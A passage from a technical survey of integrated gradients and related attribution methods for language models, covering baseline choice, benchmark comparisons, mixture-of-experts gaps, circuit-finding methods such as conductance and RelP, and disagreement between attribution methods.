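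SIG preserves symmetry between words but not between single dimensions. Enguehard writes that it does not preserve symmetry, and gives the example of a model in which $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$. But if both words are $w$ and $\mu$ is the [MASK] embedding, their scores before normalization are $F(w,w) - F(\mu,w)$ and $F(w,w) - F(w,\mu)$, which are equal. Symmetry does fail for single dimensions in the product $pqr$, where $p$ and $q$ belong to one word and $r$ to another. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 for each, SIG gives ½ to $p$ and 1 to $r$, although swapping them never changes the output.

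## How well does the method work on generative language models?

Most of the experiments with baselines and paths used BERT-style classifiers and film reviews. A generative language model predicts one token at a time and adds it to the input for the next prediction. Each prediction resembles a classification with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes, so IG applies to it unchanged. But the user must choose which token to explain and which of the preceding tokens may receive a score. Choosing a baseline is also harder, because few of these models were trained with a token that represents missing input.

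### Choosing what to explain

If a model answers "The capital is Paris", the scores for its first token explain little beyond why the answer began with "The", so the scores for "Paris" are more useful. If the model wrote "Lyon" instead, the user could explain "Lyon", the correct token "Paris", or the difference between them. Only the first and third options concern what the model did.

The choice between a token's logit, probability and log-probability matters more than it might seem. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, Nguyen found that the IG rankings for a token's probability and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47. At any one point on the path the two gradients have the same direction, because

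$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p .$$

IG for the probability weights the log-probability gradient at each point on the path by $p$, which is usually tiny near the baseline, where the input gives the model almost no information, whereas IG for the log-probability weights all points equally. The two can therefore rank tokens very differently if the gradients near the baseline differ from those near the real text.

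The tokens that the model has already generated are also inputs. In the same experiment they received 29% of the absolute attribution, more than the question (25%) or the system prompt (10%). Suppose a model inserts a false claim into a summary, and most of the attribution for that claim goes to the summary's preceding words. Concluding that the source document played no part would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. If the baseline keeps the generated tokens' real embeddings, as in the earlier "noir" example, only the document's words receive attribution.

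The same device makes it possible to explain a whole answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the output is

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

with the answer held fixed while the prompt fades in. Linearity guarantees that the scores for $F$ equal the sum of the scores for the individual tokens. One IG run on the sum is enough, so a long answer doesn't need a separate run for every token.

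### The Jacobian Scopes comparison

*Jacobian Scopes* tested IG on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of narrative passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations. For both datasets, the output was the last word.

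The researchers ran IG on the logit of the correct word, with a zero baseline and 20 steps. They replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting changes in log-probability into an AOPC score, where a more negative score is better. They then repeated the test with padding vectors instead of zero vectors.

| Model and task | IG, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
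|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.27 | −1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.08 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
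| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.02 | −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

With zero vectors, IG did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve rows, about equally well in five, and better in one. The exception was translation with Gemma-3 4B, where IG beat every other method in the study. The largest gap was on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B. The AOPC score is an area over removal rates from 5 to 20%, so dividing it by 0.15 gives the average change in log-probability. That average was about −10 for gradient times input, so the probability of the correct word fell by a factor of roughly 30,000, compared with about 100 for IG.

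The study's own methods are also gradient norms, but two of them need no target token, which makes them useful for open-ended text, where no single next word is the right one to explain. Fisher Scope measures how strongly a token can move the model's final hidden vector in the direction that most changes the whole predicted distribution. Temperature Scope measures a token's effect on the length of that vector, which controls how confident the prediction is. With zero vectors, one or the other significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve rows, using one backward pass instead of IG's 20.

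### Attention sinks

*Jacobian Scopes* traces IG's poor results to the part of the path near the baseline. For a sentence in which LLaMA-3.2 predicts "liberal", the gradient at the real text pointed to "Columbia", but IG gave much of the credit to the first few tokens. Attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later positions whatever they mean, are usually at the start of the text. About 1% of the way from the baseline to the real text, the gradients were large and fell roughly exponentially with position in the text. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

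Nguyen's results fit this diagnosis, because the opening marker that scored high in OLMoE is a typical attention sink. But neither study shows that sinks explain the benchmark results. The plots cover one sentence and apparently come from LLaMA-3.2 1B, where IG was only slightly behind gradient times input. The benchmark never evaluated the gradient at 1% of the path, because the first of its 20 points was at 5%. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why IG kept up with gradient times input on Qwen2.5, even though the baseline and number of steps were the same.

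The study's scoring of words may be part of the problem. For both IG and gradient times input, it took the L2 norm over each token's embedding dimensions instead of the signed sum. All six models normalize each token's vector by its root mean square at the start of every layer, so shrinking a vector barely changes the result. BERT's normalization caused a similar problem for the zero baseline.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to the scores. Let the embedding be $(3,4)$, and let the output be the first coordinate after dividing the vector by its length, which is 0.6. At the point $\alpha(3,4)$, multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives

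$$\left( \frac{0.384}{\alpha},\ -\frac{0.384}{\alpha} \right).$$

The two numbers grow without limit near the baseline but always cancel in the signed sum. With 20 steps their averages are 1.38 and −1.38, so the L2 norm is 1.95, compared with 0.54 for gradient times input. With 200 steps the norm rises to 3.19, so adding steps makes the score worse. The signed sum is also wrong, because it stays at 0 and misses the jump from 0 to 0.6 next to the baseline.

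Real models soften this effect because they add a small constant before dividing, and a skip connection carries the original vector past the normalization. Still, the example gives a reason, unrelated to attention sinks, why gradients might be large near a zero baseline. A vector norm preserves these large gradients, while a signed sum would largely cancel them. The study tested neither signed sums nor a second baseline for IG, and it used only 20 steps, far fewer than the 500 or more that Wang and Atanasova needed for similar models.

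In the padding results, IG's large deficit on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B disappears, and so does its win on translation with Gemma-3 4B. For the 1B model, all the gradient methods are within 0.02 of one another, so this version of the test can hardly rank them. The methods still tie on Qwen2.5, while IG's deficit on LLaMA-3.2 grows in all four rows. The study therefore gives good evidence against this version of IG for LLaMA-3.2, but it doesn't support the broader claim in its appendix that IG "performs poorly for LLMs".

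### Other comparisons

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, 2026) also report poor results for IG. They placed a passage from a story before a science passage that contained the answer to a question, then computed attributions for the first token of the model's answer. Their score is the share of attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the share on the whole story. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, which could mean that it favored the story because the story came first.

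But a method that gave every word the same score would do about as badly. In the example they print, the story has 15 words and the science sentence has 13. If four of those 13 are relevant, equal scores give $(4 - 15)/28 = -0.39$. IG may therefore have spread its attribution evenly instead of favoring early tokens. The comparison with other methods is even harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for their own method, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1.

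*GrAInS* (2025), by contrast, found IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The result held for both language models and vision-language models, which *GrAInS* uses attributions to steer while they generate text. The comparison did not include gradient times input, so it doesn't directly contradict *Jacobian Scopes*.

### Models that switch between experts

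Integrated gradients can miss part of the change in output in some current models, whatever baseline word is used. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many expert blocks. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the input, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. The gradient doesn't register this jump. For example, if the output is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, all the gradients and scores are zero, although the output changed by 1. The proof of completeness assumes that there are no such jumps.

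Nguyen measured the effect in OLMoE on 60 questions. The median completeness gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts to the one made for the real text, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. But the scores then add up to the change in output of a modified model, whose choice of experts doesn't change when words are missing.

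The ranking could still be useful when the gap was large. With the ordinary router, removing the top-scored tokens did more damage than removing random ones for 91% of the generated tokens. The size of the gap was at most weakly correlated with how well the ranking did (−0.26).

### Long contexts

IG with 500 steps needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes over the full prompt and answer, which takes a lot of compute when the prompt is a long document. Noise can also accumulate when a method scores generated tokens one after another, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

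Good attribution scores are also harder to tell from bad ones on longer texts. In *ICE* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by changing the models' inputs, the measured differences shrank from 11.8% on the short Stanford sentiment texts to less than 2.1% on the longer IMDB reviews. So when two methods tie on long texts, the test may be too weak to separate them.

*DeltaTrace* replaces IG's many steps with two forward passes and one backward pass. It runs the model on the real prompt and on the reference prompt, then replaces each derivative in the backward pass with the ratio of the actual changes between the two runs. When two changing quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally. For "not good" this gives −1 and 0, the same as IG. Completeness holds exactly, and neither forward pass contains a blend of two embeddings, although the backward pass uses averages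 of the two runs. The method is not implementation invariant, for the same reason as DeepLIFT.

The researchers compared it with six other methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks using Qwen3-8B, and it had the best deletion score on ten. They did not include IG, so the results show that attribution can work on long prompts, but not how well IG would do.

### Reasoning traces

When a model reasons before it answers, much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning. Suppose the prompt asks about the author of a play, the model first writes "Shakespeare", and the answer depends only on that word. If the user explains the answer while holding the reasoning fixed, the prompt gets no credit. Explaining the reasoning and the answer together credits the prompt words that led to "Shakespeare", but it also credits prompt words for digressions that didn't affect the answer.

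*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph that connects each generated token to the prompt and to earlier generated tokens. Any attribution method for a single prediction, including IG, can supply the connections. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which takes the attribution that lands on intermediate tokens and traces it back for a few steps. On tasks that require tracking a variable through several assignments, *DeltaTrace* attributed the answer directly, without tracing it through intermediate tokens, and recovered 88% of the relevant text on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace with three steps. The two methods also score single steps differently, so this comparison doesn't settle whether tracing helps.

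IG can also measure how parts of a reasoning trace affect the final answer. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies IG with a padding baseline to the trace and combines the token scores into two numbers for each segment, one for the strength of the attribution and one for how consistent its direction is. It cautions that tokens with negative scores may belong to a wrong attempt that the model needed to find the right solution. A negative score shows that the tokens lowered the output for the final answer given the rest of the trace, so it doesn't show that the model would have reached the answer without them.

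### Models trained with missing tokens

Masked diffusion language models have a better candidate for the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* introduces Steerling-8B, which was trained to fill in masked tokens. Each block of training text had its own masking rate, drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so a heavily masked prompt is a normal input for this model, unlike for BERT. Its developer, Guide Labs, uses the [MASK] embedding as the IG baseline and argues that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent.

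This is a good reason to trust the model's output at the baseline, but it doesn't establish that the scores are faithful. The developers define a word's attribution as the change in the output when [MASK] replaces that word alone, which is the leave-one-out score. They then compute IG. If all the words are interpolated from the baseline together, as in ordinary IG, the IG and leave-one-out scores can differ, as they did for "not good". If only one word is interpolated at a time, the method is Sequential IG, whose signed sums are leave-one-out scores. This model's training makes leave-one-out at least as well founded as IG, because both texts that leave-one-out compares resemble the training data. The developers report no deletion test of their IG scores.

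The completeness gap also shrinks slowly in this model. Nguyen of Guide Labs measured a gap of 26% with 128 steps and 18% with 256 steps for the base version. The version trained to follow instructions still had a gap of 13% with 2,048 steps. These runs used a zero baseline, so the gap may differ with a [MASK] baseline.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* used a masked prompt as the baseline in a model with 355 million parameters. With 1,000 steps, the relative gap stayed below 0.8% at every layer and generation step tested. However, this check covered only one generated text, and the main experiments used 12 steps.

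In one of those experiments, the model had to choose between two answers by following a chain of facts in the prompt. The scores concentrated on the correct chain almost as much when the model chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. The researchers conclude that the model found the right facts and then misused them. Alternatively, the scores may pick out facts relevant to the question whether or not those facts decided the answer. Changing the facts and checking whether the answer changes would help separate the two explanations.

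## How is the method applied to components inside a model?

Word scores can show that a model used the right facts, but not what it did with them. To find out, researchers score the model's components, the parts that do the computing. In a language model, these are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum at each position that later components take as input. A connection is the part of a component's input that comes from one earlier component. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for some behavior.

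The user has to choose the baseline and path again, because the model computes a neuron's activation from the words instead of receiving it as input. The baseline activation could be zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its activation on another prompt. For the path, the user can move the word embeddings in a straight line, which usually moves the activations along a curve. The user can instead move the activations themselves in a straight line, but this path may pass through combinations that the model never produces.

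### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the path between inputs and use the chain rule to work out how much of the IG scores flows through a neuron. If $y$ is the neuron's activation, its conductance is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \sum_k (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives taken at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Each term of the sum is the part of one input's score that passes through the neuron, so a user can also ask which neurons carried the credit for "not". Lundstrom and colleagues use this idea to find the neurons behind a chosen region of an image.

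The formula is slow to compute as written, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it. The factor $x_k - x'_k$ is the speed at which input $k$ moves along the path, so the sum over inputs is just the speed at which $y$ moves:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x^{(s)}} \big( y^{(s)} - y^{(s-1)} \big).$$

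Here $x^{(s)}$ is the input after $s$ of $m$ steps, and $y^{(s)}$ is the activation at that input. Conductance is therefore a path method on the hidden layer, and the inputs determine its curved path. It takes about as much computation as ordinary IG. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applied this version to a language model that ranks search results.

Conductance is linear in $f$, and it gives zero to a neuron that never affects the output or is never affected by the inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove completeness for any single hidden layer, but the proof assumes that all influence on the output passes through that layer. In a language model, the residual stream carries information around every block of neurons, so the scores of one block don't add up to the change in the output. Adding up the scores of neurons in all layers doesn't help, because influence that passes through several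 neurons in turn is counted several times. Completeness holds for the whole residual stream at one depth.

A curved path can also double back. Suppose that, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, one neuron rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, as $y = 4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, while a second rises steadily, as $z = \alpha$. If the output is $yz$, the conductances of $y$ and $z$ are −⅔ and ⅔, although $y$ and the output are both 0 at each end of the path.

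Early experiments gave mixed results on whether conductance improves on a single gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored the filters of an image network, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of a picture. They trained small classifiers to tell five kinds of object apart using only the top-scored filters. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation, and with twenty it was 88% and 84%. But gradient times activation better predicted the effect of removing a filter, with a correlation of 0.92 between score and effect, compared with 0.79 for conductance. They point out that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favors the simpler score. However, when Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in a layer at once, in a network that reads handwritten digits, gradient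 times the change in activation predicted the effect as well as conductance did. The average errors were 457.3 and 457.9 in one layer and 255.3 and 255.5 in the next.

### Simpler formulas

Recent work on language models mostly uses three other formulas. Let $\Delta y$ be the activation on the real prompt $x$ minus the activation on the baseline prompt $x'$.

IG with interpolated inputs averages the gradient along the path between the inputs, then multiplies by the entire change in activation:

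$$\Delta y \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x^{(s)}} .$$

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as conductance with a misspecified path integral. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate along the path. Otherwise, the scores may not add up to the change in the output.

IG with interpolated activations leaves the prompt alone and moves the activation in a straight line:

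$$\Delta y \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x,\; y \,=\, y(x') + \frac{s}{m} \Delta y} .$$

If only one component moves, the exact integral is the output on the real prompt minus the output with that component's activation swapped for its baseline value. Researchers call this swap activation patching. The integral is then a leave-one-out score for components, for the same reason that Sequential IG is one for words. If all the components of a layer move together, their scores add up to the effect of swapping the whole layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues report ten backward passes for a model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons per token, so their program must move many neurons at once.

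Attribution patching uses a single gradient:

$$\Delta y \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x} .$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. This estimate is one-step IG with the gradient taken at the real prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues warn that one common implementation of IG with interpolated inputs counts its steps from the baseline prompt, so its one-step version takes the gradient there instead.

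All three formulas are linear in $f$, and all give zero to a component that has the same activation in both runs.

### A counterfactual prompt as the baseline

Zero is a poor baseline for many components, because a neuron's activation of zero can carry information. A counterfactual prompt, which changes only the property under study, gives every component a baseline value that the model produces on an actual input.

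Suppose that a model continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Let $f$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Let $p$ be the activation of a neuron that responds to plural nouns and $q$ that of a neuron in the same layer that responds to singular ones, and suppose that

$$f(p,q) = 2 - 4q + 4pq .$$

On "The parents", $p = 1$, $q = 0$ and $f = 2$. On "The parent", $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $f = -2$. With zero activations as the baseline, the attributions for "The parents" sum to 0, because $f$ is already 2 when both neurons are inactive. With "The parent" as the baseline, they sum to 4.

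The two methods that interpolate inputs also depend on how the neurons respond to blends of "parent" and "parents". Suppose $p$ rises steadily along the path while $q$ falls steadily and reaches 0 at the halfway point.

| Method | Plural neuron | Singular neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| IG, interpolated inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| IG, interpolated activations, both neurons together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
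| IG, interpolated activations, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution patching misses both neurons because each backs up the other. Turning off the plural neuron doesn't change the output while the singular neuron is inactive, and turning on the singular neuron doesn't change it while the plural neuron is active. This is another case of saturation, and actually patching the neurons one at a time would miss them too. The gradient at the other end of the path overestimates their effects, giving each neuron an attribution of 4.

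Conductance gives the singular neuron more credit only because that neuron switches off sooner on the path between the two nouns, at blends that don't correspond to any word. Interpolating the activations avoids these blends, but it passes through a state in which both neurons are half active, which real prompts may never cause.

### From IG to RelP

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested IG with interpolated activations on pairs of this kind, using Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates. They computed scores from 300 pairs per template and evaluated them on 40 others. To test a circuit, they kept the highest-scoring components, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

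Scoring individual MLP neurons produced circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. The researchers suggest that this is because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a meaning. The axes of the output, like those of an embedding, are largely arbitrary.

They then replaced IG with RelP, which multiplies the same activation difference by a modified gradient. In the backward pass, RelP holds constant the attention weights, the factor by which each normalization layer rescales its input, and the factor by which the activation function scales a neuron. The MLP still multiplies pairs of numbers. For a product $gu$, gradient times input gives a total of $2gu$, the same double counting as in the "not good" example, so RelP halves the gradient there.

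With about 200 neurons, RelP kept nearly all of the logit difference, and it did better than IG in almost every setting. It took one backward pass, compared with ten for IG. Ten steps is few for IG, so the comparison may partly reflect numerical error.

RelP does not satisfy all the axioms. Like DeepLIFT, it is not implementation invariant, since its rules apply to particular operations inside the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues prove completeness only for a baseline of zero. When the baseline is a counterfactual prompt, RelP still takes its constants from the real prompt alone, so the scores may not add up to the difference between the two outputs.

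The same formulas can score connections. To measure how much neuron $s$ contributes to a later neuron $t$, the user explains the activation of $t$ instead of the model's output. If $A_{s \to t}$ is that score and $A_t$ is the score of $t$ for the output, the credit that flows along the connection is

$$\frac{A_{s \to t}}{y_t}\, A_t .$$

The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons had up to 500,000 connections among them per example. When RelP chose which candidates to keep, about a tenth of them preserved more than 80% of the logit difference.

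The researchers also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. RelP identified 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions show that the neurons matter better than the scores do, but they test only the neurons the researchers chose.

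### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares such methods on whole attention heads, whole MLPs and the connections between them. It covers twelve task-model pairs, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification (completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science questions. For each circuit size, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring parts and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains.

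Arora, Wu and colleagues report how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower values are better. The results below are for connections in Llama 3.1.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG, interpolated inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
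| IG, interpolated activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Interpolating activations gave almost the same results as interpolating inputs on the first three tasks, but much worse results on ARC. RelP and attribution patching have the same average on the benchmark, although Arora, Wu and colleagues call RelP the best method.

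In the paper that introduced Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), Arora, Acharya and colleagues scored the components themselves on all twelve pairings. MAttr learns its scores by gradient descent. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, partly replaces the lower-scored components with their counterfactual activations, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After one step of plain gradient descent from equal scores, the ranking is on average close to that of IG with interpolated inputs, where the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path has weight $6t(1-t)$. Further training moves the ranking away from IG's.

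The validation results use two measures, CPR and compactness, and higher is better for both. CPR is faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes. Compactness is the share of examples in which the circuit still scores the right answer above the alternative, averaged with more weight on small circuits.

| Method | Backward passes per example | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
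| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| IG, interpolated inputs | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance | 5 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| IG, interpolated inputs | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, interpolated inputs | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| MAttr | 1 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Increasing the number of steps from five to ten improved the results substantially, but increasing it to thirty made no further difference. Most of the gain came from a few pairings of model and task. For Qwen2.5 on indirect objects, CPR rose from 0.25, roughly the score of a random order, to 1.37.

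Conductance and IG with interpolated inputs have almost equal average scores, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues say the two methods "seem to strongly agree". Such agreement would mean that activations change at a fairly steady rate along the path. But they report conductance only with five steps, where both methods fail on some of the same tasks but differ on others. For example, for Llama on the indirect-object task, conductance scored 0.62 and IG 0.39.

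RelP did much worse here than on connections, possibly in part because it treats attention weights as fixed. It therefore gives a component no credit for affecting the answer by changing where a later head attends. AttnLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, lets credit pass through the attention weights, and its CPR was nearly twice RelP's.

MAttr led in CPR, but faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that push against the answer, so its CPR of 2.06 means that its circuits favored the answer more strongly than the full model did. MAttr barely beat ten-step IG on compactness, and IG was slightly ahead for individual MLP neurons in Llama, averaging about 0.60 against 0.56 across four agreement and four arithmetic tasks. MAttr is the better choice for finding components that push toward an answer, but ten-step IG finds small circuits that preserve the answer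 about as well and needs no training.

### Dividing a single attention weight

Attention weights determine which information a head moves, so they can be worth explaining in their own right. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use IG to divide one attention weight among the earlier components that caused it. Their method, ACC++, splits each component's output along the directions the head is sensitive to. Each piece $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the head's raw score $a_j$ for position $j$, and these contributions sum exactly to $a_j$. The only nonlinear step left is the softmax, which turns the raw scores into attention weights.

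This makes the path easy to write down. If the baseline sets every contribution to zero, the attention weights at stage $\alpha$ are $w(\alpha) = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha a)$, and the score of piece $i$ for the weight on position $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 w_s(\alpha) \Big( c_{is} - \sum_j w_j(\alpha)\, c_{ij} \Big)\, d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to the attention weight minus $1/n$, the weight each of $n$ positions would get if the head attended to them all equally. Computing the integral doesn't require running the language model again.

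For example, suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. One piece adds 2 to the raw score of the first position and nothing to the second, and another piece adds 1 to both. The raw scores are 3 and 1, so the weight on the first position is 0.88. IG attributes the whole 0.38 increase from 0.50 to the first piece. The second piece gets zero because it raises both scores equally, although it accounts for a third of the first position's raw score.

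ACC++ then removes the highest-scoring pieces one by one, recomputing the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that produced those pieces. Because ACC++ recomputes the weight, a bad IG ranking would make the circuit larger than necessary but could not make the method accept a set of pieces whose removal leaves the weight above the threshold.

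On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the circuits averaged 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version that used a linear stand-in for the softmax. The new version also defines the pieces more narrowly, so IG may account for only part of the reduction in size. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe what the connections carry, and the descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the connections in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

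## Where do gradient scores conflict with those of other methods?

Attribution methods often give the same word different scores, and this doesn't have to mean that one of them has failed. The model $g(a,b) = b - 2a^2 b$, which matches the original "not good" model on every text, is small enough for us to compare four methods on it by hand. It outputs 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good".

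Leave-one-out removes one word and keeps the other, which gives these scores for "not" and "good":

$$g(1,1) - g(0,1) = -1 - 1 = -2, \qquad g(1,1) - g(1,0) = -1 - 0 = -1 .$$

The gradient of $g$ is $(-4ab,\ 1 - 2a^2)$, so gradient times input at $(1,1)$ gives $(-4, -1)$. The Shapley values are $(-1, 0)$, the same as for the original model, and the IG scores are $(-\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | What the score measures |
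|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 | The change if this word alone disappears |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 | The average change when this word arrives, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients | −4/3 | 1/3 | −1 | This word's share of the change as all the words fade in together |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −1 | −5 | The change if the slope at the real text held all the way down to zero |

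All four methods rank "not" as the most important word, but their scores for "good" differ. It counts against the sentiment in two rows, for it in one and not at all in another. The calculations are all correct, but only the first row shows what deleting "good" would do, and the other rows would mislead a user who wants to know that.

How much the methods conflict also depends on the model. For the original model, $b - 2ab$, leave-one-out and gradient times input both give $(-2, -1)$, while IG and the Shapley value both give $(-1, 0)$. For a model that adds a fixed amount for each word, all four methods would give the same scores.

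### Rankings from two kinds of classifier

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured how often such conflicts occur in trained models. They compared DistilBERT with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads the text once in each direction. The models classified film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), predicted whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI), and predicted whether two questions are duplicates (Quora). They trained three copies of each model, explained 500 test examples per copy, and used padding as the baseline wherever a method needed one.

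The table shows the average Kendall's tau between IG's word rankings and those of four other methods. Tau is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For DistilBERT, the attention scores come from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace attention back to the input.

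| Model and dataset | LIME | DeepLIFT | Attention | Grad-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT, Quora | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
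| BiLSTM, MNLI | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| BiLSTM, Quora | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

A tau of 0.29 means IG and LIME rank about 64% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for two random rankings. With DeepLIFT, the figure is barely above 52% for DistilBERT on SST-2.

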